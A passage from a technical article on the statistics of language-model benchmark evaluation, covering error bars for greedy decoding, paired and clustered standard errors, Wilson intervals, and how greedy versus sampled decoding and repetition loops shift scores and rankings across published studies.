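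Data from real models are consistent with this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The choice of questions caused most of the noise at temperature 0.2, and the draw of attempts caused most of it at 0.8, but total noise was similar at both. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models on four benchmarks, and in all 16 cases the greedy score had a larger standard error than the average of 50 sampled attempts. On the 756 questions of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Ministral 8B's standard error was 1.82 points with greedy decoding and 0.91 with sampling. A greedy evaluation would need four times as many questions to be that precise. The difference hardly matters on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. Llama 3.1 8B's standard errors there were 0.45 points with greedy decoding and 0.39 with sampling.

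### Do error bars apply to deterministic outputs?

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors in a checklist whether they report error bars. In some papers from 2026, authors answer that greedy decoding makes error bars unnecessary. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) write in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, a benchmark of questions about hospital records, that greedy decoding produces deterministic outputs "for which error bars do not apply". *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) omits error bars because the test sets are fixed and variance between runs is minimal.

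In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. Each model's score still has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100 questions, so a lead of two is no evidence that the second model is better.

*WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, makes the same mistake after a careful check. Three greedy runs on different GPUs each got 278 of 510 tasks right (54.5%), and the paper concludes that training is the only source of variance in its numbers. The reruns show that random variation between attempts added no variance, but the choice of 510 tasks still gives the score a standard error of 2.2 points, far more than the 0.4-point range the paper found between training runs on this benchmark.

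The claim is right if accuracy means performance on exactly the benchmark's questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of the same kind. A greedy run measures benchmark accuracy without sampling error, provided the hardware and software reproduce the same output, which is hard to guarantee in practice. Sometimes benchmark accuracy is all that matters, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public.

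Most papers draw broader conclusions than that. Kim and colleagues want to know how well models answer clinical questions in general, so the choice of questions matters. According to NIST's *New Report* page, some pairs of models differ significantly on GPQA Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the distinction can change a conclusion.

The standard error is calculated as if benchmark questions were drawn at random from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical. In practice, experts write the questions and then filter them. The standard error is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out any bias in how the experts chose the questions, but that doesn't justify treating the error as zero.

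Papers also sometimes describe their decoding as deterministic when it isn't. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) omits error bars because of its "deterministic or near-deterministic decoding settings", but its methods section gives a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9.

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) acknowledges that greedy outputs don't vary between runs and rightly uses a bootstrap to estimate the error from the choice of questions. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new sets of questions, with replacement, from the existing ones. The 95% intervals are about ±6 points on the two benchmarks with 229 and 254 questions, and ±3 or less on the two with more than 1,200. The paper's new method scored higher than ordinary decoding in all eight comparisons, but the paper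 says the intervals are too wide to establish a significant difference.

### Paired comparison

Those intervals describe each method separately, which is a weak way to compare two methods tested on the same questions. If a set of questions happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each question first. With d_i as model A's score minus model B's on question i, and d̄ as the average difference, the two standard errors are

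$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose that, in greedy runs on GPQA Diamond, model A gets 158 questions right and model B gets 148, a difference of 5.1 points.

| Analysis | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | not used | not used | 4.2 | −3.2 to 13.3 |
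| Paired, models disagree on 20 questions | 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 9.4 |
| Paired, models disagree on 60 questions | 35 | 25 | 3.9 | −2.6 to 12.7 |

The same two scores can be good evidence that A is better, or hardly any, depending on how often the models disagree. A table of totals doesn't show how often they disagree, so Miller recommends that reports include the paired differences and their standard errors.

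If only the totals are available, a reader can roughly estimate the paired standard error from the standard error of one model's score. Wang found that the two were close across many benchmarks and pairs of models with similar scores. At 80% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a lead of less than about 5.6 points could easily be chance.

Averaging over many sampled attempts lets a paired comparison detect smaller differences than pairing alone. For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of 11 points at the 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Greedy runs can benefit only from pairing. Wang also found that, in paired comparisons at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, randomness in the sampled attempts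 usually causes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging removes the larger source of noise.

### Questions that belong together

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misunderstands the text may get all its questions wrong. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has m questions and the correlation between scores within a cluster is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

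$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The factor is 1 when ρ = 0 and rises to the square root of m when ρ = 1, because each cluster then counts as only one question.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
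| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Clustering mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are software projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

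Clusters also weaken Kim and colleagues' second argument for omitting error bars, that their benchmark is large. The 8,036 questions about the content of the records concern only 967 patients. Later questions build on earlier ones, and the wrong options often continue an earlier mistake. For a score of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points if the questions are independent and about 1.3 if each patient's questions are all right or all wrong together. The true figure is probably in between. Even an error this small matters when comparing models whose scores are close.

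Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster, so sixteen attempts at each of 198 questions are not 3,168 independent results. Treating them as independent makes the error bar too narrow. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions with all their attempts and comparing settings on the same 50 items.

### Small benchmarks

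Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that scores need error bars but argue that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

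For a single model and independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With s as the score and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{s+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Correct answers | Usual interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 158 of 198 | 74.2 to 85.4 | 73.7 to 84.8 |
| 15 of 30 | 32.1 to 67.9 | 33.2 to 66.8 |
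| 27 of 30 | 79.3 to 100.7 | 74.4 to 96.5 |
| 30 of 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 |

The objection matters most for small benchmarks that a model has nearly solved, such as AIME, which has few problems a year. In the third row, the usual interval extends above 100%. In the last row, a perfect score on 30 questions gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. For a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond, the two methods differ by about half a point, so the choice between them hardly matters.

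The Wilson interval suits a greedy run because each answer is scored 0 or 1. It doesn't suit scores averaged over several attempts, and it doesn't account for clustered questions. For small benchmarks with clusters, and for paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models, whose intervals had close to the intended coverage in their simulations.

### The case for greedy decoding

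Greedy decoding takes about one-fiftieth of the compute needed for the 50 attempts per question that Zhang and colleagues collected. Their formula also shows that, for a fixed total number of attempts, using new questions reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. With difficulty spread evenly, as in Miller's example, one attempt at each of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while ten attempts at each of 100 questions give 3.2. A greedy run on the 1,000 questions also has a standard error of about 1.6. This argument doesn't apply to AIME, where there are no more questions to add.

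A greedy run also has fewer settings to choose and report, because there is no temperature to tune or random seed to record. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) used greedy decoding because it eliminated the variation between seeds and gave the highest accuracy in a test of several temperatures. That test covered only one model, so it is weak support for the paper's claim that the models' ranking would probably stay the same at moderate temperatures.

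Researchers who compare training methods have a more technical reason to use greedy decoding. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that training can make a model's probabilities sharper, which has the same effect as a lower temperature. In the three-token example about the capital of France, doubling the logits raises sampled pass@1 at temperature 1 from 0.665 to 0.867, although the model still ranks the cities in the same order. The greedy answer doesn't change, so a greedy score can't rise for this reason. A researcher may want to exclude the increase in the sampled score, but a user who samples from the sharper model does get more correct answers.

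Greedy decoding is also the right test for a product that runs at temperature 0, such as a program that extracts data from documents and should treat the same document the same way each time. Zhang and colleagues object that deterministic generation doesn't match how people use language models in practice. Their criticism is fair for greedy scores of a chat assistant that samples its replies, but it doesn't apply to the data-extraction program.

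Evaluators can't always choose the temperature, however. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested temperature 0 from every model because its task has only one correct answer, but 33 models rejected or ignored the setting. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixes the temperature of gpt-5-mini at 1. Kim and colleagues ran each model once, using greedy decoding for 15 models, a temperature of 0.6 for five models whose developer recommends it, and the default setting for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Comparing the greedy group with the others means comparing a greedy score with a single random sample, and rerunning the sampled models would show how much of the gap came from chance.

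## Experiments that change only the decoding

In theory, a greedy score and a sampled pass@1 score can differ by almost any amount. Several research groups have measured the difference by running the same models on the same questions and changing only the decoding. Their results seem to conflict. In a 2024 study, one chat model scored 27 points lower on HumanEval with sampling than with greedy decoding, but in a 2026 study, a small reasoning model scored 15 points higher on mathematics with sampling.

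### Chat models at temperature 1

Song and colleagues ran the 2024 study and presented it at NAACL, a language technology conference, in April 2025. They ran each of seven chat models once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling, depending on the benchmark. For sampling, they set both temperature and top-p to 1, so the software drew tokens from the models' unaltered probabilities.

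Three of the benchmarks, MMLU-Redux, GSM8K and HumanEval, have definite answers. MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of 3,000 MMLU questions, which the models answered in writing after some reasoning. The sampled scores are averages over 32 runs on MMLU-Redux and 128 runs on the other two.

| Model | MMLU-Redux, greedy | Sampled | GSM8K, greedy | Sampled | HumanEval, greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
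| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 83.2 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 65.5 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.1 | 49.6 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 | 61.7 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

On MMLU-Redux, the greedy and sampled scores differ by less than three points for every model, and Llama-3-8B scores higher with sampling. (A second table in the paper lists Qwen2-7B's greedy score as 61.0 instead of 64.4, which would put it slightly below the model's sampled score.) On GSM8K and HumanEval, all seven models score higher with greedy decoding. The gap on HumanEval ranges from 5.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo to 26.7 for Llama-3-8B.

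Song and colleagues explain the stability of MMLU-Redux by its small set of possible answers. A model can slip in its reasoning and still choose the right letter, whereas one wrong token can make a program fail every test. Suppose each sampled token has a 0.5% chance of breaking the program. A 100-token program then has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of avoiding such an error, even if greedy decoding would have written it correctly.

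Sampling at temperature 1 without a top-p cut-off tends to lower the scores of models of this kind, because even very improbable tokens can be chosen. Lowering the temperature does not always close the gap with greedy decoding. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, WizardCoder-CodeLlama's best sampled score on HumanEval was still almost 12 points below its greedy score.

Sampling lowered GSM8K scores more for smaller Qwen2 models. Relative to greedy decoding, the score fell by 55% at 0.5 billion parameters, 42% at 1.5 billion and 14% at 7 billion. The Yi models show no such trend on HumanEval, where the 9B model lost a larger share of its score than the 6B model.

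Results on open-ended tasks were mixed. On AlpacaEval, where a model grader compares each response with one from a reference model, six of the seven models did slightly better with sampling. On Arena-Hard, which uses a similar comparison, six of the seven did better with greedy decoding, by up to 7.6 points. Song and colleagues point out that half of AlpacaEval's tasks ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve writing or fixing code. The Arena-Hard result therefore fits the pattern on HumanEval.

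### A correct answer that the model seldom gives

Song and colleagues show one GSM8K question in detail. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost is more than $10 per class attended. The question is how many classes he can miss. He has to attend at least six, so the answer is 4.

Qwen2-7B's greedy solution divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted 6 from the ten classes to get 4. When the model sampled 128 answers to the same question, 89% were wrong.

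The greedy solution to this question subtracts a price from a number of classes, and its answer is right only by coincidence. The paper still presents the question as one that greedy decoding solves. It adds a full point to the greedy score but only 0.11 to sampled pass@1. This is the rounding described in the previous section, and here the sampled score better reflects what the model can do.

### How the rankings changed

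Switching from greedy decoding to sampling changed the order of the models on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo replaced Yi-1.5-34B in first place, and Qwen2-7B fell from third to fifth. Llama-3-8B fell from fourth to sixth on HumanEval but rose from last to fifth on MMLU-Redux.

Some of these changes start from a near tie. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B leads Yi-1.5-9B on GSM8K by 83.5 to 82.9, a difference of about eight questions out of 1,319, which is too small to be evidence that Qwen2-7B is better. With sampling, Qwen2-7B clearly trails, by 72.0 to 81.0.

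Other changes are more serious because they reverse large leads. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B leads Yi-1.5-6B by nine points with greedy decoding, far more than chance would explain, but trails it by 1.1 points with sampling. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B leads Yi-1.5-6B by 10.3 points with greedy decoding but trails it by 3.9 points with sampling at temperature 1.

### Milder sampling

For *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 attempts per question from newer models at a temperature of 0.7, which allows the same comparison. IFEval tests whether responses follow precise instructions, such as a length limit. The table shows the greedy score minus the sampled score, in points.

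| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | +0.5 | +3.4 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.4 | +0.3 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Ministral 8B | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.6 | −1.1 |

The gaps are much smaller than in the 2024 study, and greedy decoding no longer always gives the higher score. On MuSR, all four models scored higher with sampling. Only two pairs of models swapped ranks, one on IFEval and one on MuSR. The models in each pair were less than two points apart with greedy decoding and 0.1 points apart with sampling.

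The lower temperature probably explains part of the improvement, but the models and prompts also changed. None of the four benchmarks tests code, where the gaps had been largest.

A 2024 study by Renze and Guven, cited by Song and colleagues, found that temperatures from 0 to 1 had no statistically significant effect on multiple-choice performance. Song and colleagues' own temperature sweep with Llama-3-8B on MMLU agreed. At a temperature of 1.5, however, the model struggled to solve GSM8K and HumanEval problems at all. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that decoding has no effect on multiple-choice scores. Llama-3-8B's 2.9-point gap on MMLU-Redux is about four times the standard deviation of its sampled runs, which is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

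### Runs that vary too much

Both studies also report how much single sampled runs differ, and some of these figures are larger than chance allows. If a model's attempts at n questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score between runs cannot exceed

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For HumanEval's 164 questions, the limit is 3.9 points. Song and colleagues report 4.9 points for both Yi-1.5-6B and Yi-1.5-9B, and 4.7 for Qwen2-7B.

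*Beyond the Singular* reports that the best and worst of 50 runs of Llama 3.1 8B differed by 10.0 points on MMLU-Pro and 18.6 on GSM8K. If the attempts were independent, gaps of about 2 and 4 points would be typical.

Something must therefore have shifted many answers in the same run. The software might have reused random numbers across questions, or a run might have partly failed. Neither paper discusses this. The averages are more reliable, because one run out of 50 that scores 10 points too low lowers the average by only 0.2 points. But the reported ranges are poor evidence of how much the score of a single sampled run varies by chance.

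### Repeated coding tasks

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling for code in *EvaLooop*. A model writes a program from a description, summarises the program, then writes a new program from the summary. This continues until a program fails its tests or the model completes ten loops. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 loops with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Fang and colleagues conclude that sampling brings no measurable benefit for code and use greedy decoding for the rest of the paper.

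An equal average can hide differences between models, and the paper's own temperature test suggests that it does. This test uses a score that also reflects how well the summaries keep their meaning. Here are five of the 13 models:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.69 | 7.67 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 7.07 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
| GPT-4o | 7.04 | 7.04 | 6.61 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 6.34 | 5.38 | 4.78 |
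| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.64 | 2.53 | 1.25 |

Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the scores of the six strongest models fell by 0.03 on average, and those of the other seven fell by 0.83. The gap between weaker and stronger models was therefore smaller under greedy decoding than at temperature 0.8. The ranking hardly changed, because the models that lost most were already near the bottom. The rank correlation between the order at temperature 0 and the average order at higher temperatures was 0.97.

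Greedy decoding also did best on the short word problems of *The Communication Bottleneck*, where the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode.

### Why reasoning models get stuck

Greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop during long answers. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens and often returns to an earlier step. After a passage has appeared several times, the repetition itself can make another copy the most probable continuation. Under greedy decoding, the model then repeats the passage until it reaches the token limit and never gives an answer.

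Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, measured how much the question still affects token probabilities inside such a loop. They computed the log-probability of each token in greedy responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B twice, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. The average absolute difference was 0.0998 before a loop began and 0.0012 inside the loop. Once the model is in a loop, its next token depends almost entirely on the repeated text rather than the question.

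Sampling gives the model a chance to leave. Suppose that, inside a loop, the next token of the repeated passage always has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the alternative's probability to about 0.0005. The chance that the model departs from the passage at least once is then:

| Decoding | Within 100 tokens | Within 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
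| Temperature 0.6 | 5% | 61% |
| Temperature 1 | 63% | almost 100% |

At the moderate temperatures that developers recommend, sampling should therefore reduce endless repetition but not eliminate it.

Alibaba tells users in the 2025 model card for Qwen3 not to use greedy decoding when the model reasons before answering, because it can cause endless repetition. DeepSeek also described repetition under greedy decoding in its 2025 paper on R1, an early open reasoning model, and evaluated the model with sampling at temperature 0.6 instead.

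### How much accuracy the loops cost

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, compared greedy decoding with 32 sampled runs at DeepSeek's temperature. Their 1.5-billion-parameter baseline started from a distilled version of R1, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. They report the share of wrong answers caused by repetition, from which the share of all questions lost to repetition can be calculated.

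| | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, greedy | 78.8% | 62.5% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy, sampled | 80.3% | 63.6% | 22.5% |
| Questions lost to repetition, greedy | 6.6% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Questions lost to repetition, sampled | 3.7% | 10.2% | 20.2% |

On AIME 2024, sampling cut the share of questions on which the model got stuck repeating itself from 40% to 20%, but accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. The model probably gets stuck mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly anyway. A high repetition rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much greedy decoding lowers accuracy.

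Changing the decoding hardly affected the paper's main comparison, between its new method and the baseline. On AIME 2024, the new method led by 6.7 points with greedy decoding and 6.6 with sampling. On the other two benchmarks, its lead was 0.8 points larger with sampling.

Jiang and colleagues found a much larger gap for a similar model. Their October 2026 paper is about choosing training questions, and its appendix repeats every evaluation with greedy decoding. The sampled scores come from four attempts per question at temperature 0.6. Each score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the trained versions differ in the questions used for further training.

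| Model | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before training | 19.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 20 trained versions | 36.0 to 41.2 | 36.1 to 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, before training | 53.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, 10 trained versions | 56.6 to 58.1 | 39.3 to 46.1 |

For every trained version of Qwen2.5-Math, the sampling and greedy scores were within 1.7 points of each other, and the greedy score was usually higher. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, greedy decoding scored 12 to 18 points lower than sampling, except for one trained version, where it scored 10.5 points lower. The gap between the two models also depends on the decoding method. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill led by 33.7 points with sampling and by 15.9 with greedy decoding.

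Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the loops, but part of it probably comes from different token limits. They allowed DeepSeek-R1-Distill up to 32,768 tokens in the sampled evaluation and only 12,288 in the greedy one, so a correct solution that needs 15,000 tokens would count only in the sampled evaluation. For Qwen2.5-Math, the limit was 2,688 tokens in both.

The repetition rates are also evidence against loops as the whole explanation. When Jiang and colleagues generated greedy answers to the training questions, 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's answers ended in a word-for-word loop, compared with 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Yet Qwen2.5-Math lost nothing under greedy decoding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' model, a close relative of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, lost only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Repeating the greedy evaluation with the higher token limit would show how much of the gap comes from decoding.

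Whatever its cause, the gap would have changed the paper's conclusions. The version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill trained on all the questions has the lowest sampled score of the ten trained versions, 56.6, and the highest greedy score, 46.1. The sampled scores are so close that their order means little. The greedy scores look further apart, but they also vary more when training is repeated with a different random seed, with a standard deviation of 2.0 to 9.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.7 for the sampled scores. Averaging four attempts can at most halve the noise from decoding, so it doesn't explain most of this difference.

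### A reasoning model with short answers

Not every reasoning model loses points under greedy decoding. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models call a tool when they need one and then use its result. In one task type, the tool returns a value, such as a share price, that differs from the one the model probably remembers. The model passes if its answer uses the tool's value.

Soni ran all models at temperature 0 and then repeated the test with sampling for one of them, the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Its score on the 750 tasks that require a tool rose from 75.47% to 75.60%, a net gain of one task. Across all 1,000 tasks, the number of responses with runaway repetition fell from 34 to 22.

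This benchmark limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. Soni takes the result as a sign that the paper's main conclusions don't depend on greedy decoding. The result supports this for QwQ-32B, but a check on one of 19 models can't rule out that decoding favoured some of the others. Soni also doesn't state the temperature of the sampled run.

### Why the experiments disagree

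The results conflict less when read alongside their models, tasks and temperatures. A positive number in the last column means greedy decoding scored higher.

| Study | Models | Task | Sampling temperature | Greedy minus sampled, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Seven chat models | MMLU-Redux | 1 | −2.9 to +2.7 |
| Song and colleagues | The same | GSM8K | 1 | +0.7 to +11.5 |
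| Song and colleagues | The same | HumanEval | 1 | +5.5 to +26.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four chat models | Four benchmarks without code | 0.7 | −4.2 to +3.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.6 | −0.4 to +2.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.6 | −17.7 to −10.5 (unequal token limits) |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Two 1.5B reasoning models | Mathematics | 0.6 | −2.5 to −1.1 |
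| Soni | QwQ-32B | Tool use | Not stated | −0.1 |

Sampling lowers a score when it draws a bad token that the model can't recover from, and greedy decoding does so when it keeps the model in a loop or commits it to a wrong path. Which effect is larger depends on the temperature, the model and the task.

Temperature matters because bad tokens are usually improbable. In the loop example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced the probability of an alternative token from 1% to about 0.05%. An improbable token that would break a program becomes less likely in the same way. A moderate temperature can therefore prevent most of these errors and still let a model escape from a loop within several thousand tokens.

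The effect of output length depends on the model. A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake, which hurts models that can't correct themselves. Reasoning models often check their work and can recover from a wrong step, so mistakes matter less for them. But their answers also leave more room for repetition loops, which are how greedy decoding hurts performance.

Length alone doesn't predict the size of the gap. In Song and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B's greedy answers were about twice as long on MMLU as on GSM8K, but the gaps were about the same size, in opposite directions. Multiple-choice questions also limit the effect of decoding because the answer must be one of a few options. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that changing the prompt and temperature made no significant difference for the reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond.

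Comparing two scores made under different decoding rules is therefore riskiest in two cases. One is code written by a small or older chat model, where the greedy score can be more than 20 points higher than the score at a high temperature. The other is long mathematical reasoning by a small reasoning model, where the greedy score can be too low, though the experiments haven't settled by how much. On multiple-choice tests, the gap was usually under three points, which is still enough to reorder models with similar scores.

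### Models with a fixed temperature

These experiments provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2026. Outsiders can't compare decoding methods on models with a fixed temperature, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, so a greedy score for such a model is available only if its developer publishes one.

Requesting temperature 0 also doesn't prove that the model used it. Fang and colleagues report results for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at five temperatures, although OpenAI's interface has generally not let users change the temperature of these reasoning models. If the setting had no effect, each model's scores differ only because of variation between runs. The o4-mini scores range from 7.32 to 7.62, a wider spread than the gap between second and fourth place at temperature 0.

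## What happens when published results are run again

The experiments in the previous section deliberately changed the decoding and tried to hold everything else fixed. Rerunning a published result is less controlled, because the new run may use a different GPU, newer software, a different prompt and new random draws, and the original paper often doesn't report enough detail to undo these changes.

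Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran a group of open reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks. They first collected the settings behind the published scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. These are some of them:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Attempts per question | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, four sizes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 64 | 32,768 |
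| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | 32,768 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 4 | 3,072 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32,768 |
| Oat-Zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

The models were also evaluated with at least six harnesses. LIMO's published score comes from one greedy attempt per question, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B's is an average over 64 sampled attempts per question.

### Twenty runs of the same model

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each at temperature 0.8, changing only the random seed between runs (the number that starts the software's random draws). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

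The paper's text calls these figures standard deviations, but they can't be. With 30 independent questions, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed 9.1 points, and the paper's results table lists none above 8.9 for AIME 2024. The 15 points must be the gap between a model's best and worst runs. The table gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which would typically produce a gap of about 18 points over 20 runs, so chance alone can explain the swings.

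Averaging over runs helps, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small, but that may be too few for close comparisons. *Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training reasoning models, reports deviations of more than three points between evaluations of the same model with 16 or fewer attempts per question. This is about what one would expect from the standard deviation of 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured across single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of 16 runs has a standard error of 2.2 points, which falls to 1.1 with 64 runs each.

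Wen and colleagues came within 1.5 points of the published AIME 2024 scores for four models, using 64 attempts per question. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, they measured 72.3% against a published 72.6%. Published results can therefore be reproduced closely when the original and repeat evaluations both average over enough attempts and use similar settings.

### Temperature, hardware and harness

Hochlehnert and colleagues then found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable scores. Low token limits lowered scores by cutting off long solutions. Leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's question from the model's reply, also lowered scores.

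They recommend tuning the temperature for each model and comparing the models at their best settings. This is fair to models that do best at different temperatures, but it inflates scores if the tuning uses the test questions. Suppose eleven temperatures are equally good and the average score at each has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the eleven averages will then overstate the model's true score by about 2.4 points.

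The same model also scored differently on five computer clusters. The largest differences on AIME 2024 were 8 points for an OpenRS model with 1.5 billion parameters and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. With ten runs per cluster, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 to 5 points between the highest and lowest cluster averages. Hardware may have contributed to the rest, but its effect is probably well below 8 points.

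According to the paper's text, scores generally differ by one to two points between harnesses, but neither of the two models in its table fits this description. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both lighteval and evalchemy, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance. In the paper's later tests, S1.1-7B averaged 19.0% over ten runs in lighteval.

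### Which training gains survived

The rerun was mainly a check on claims about reinforcement learning, which in these papers means training a model by rewarding correct answers. Several groups had started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and reported improvements. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested those groups' models in one harness on one type of GPU, with ten runs per model on AIME.

In the table below, the number after ± is the standard error of the gain, calculated from the standard deviations in the paper. It covers only the randomness of the attempts.

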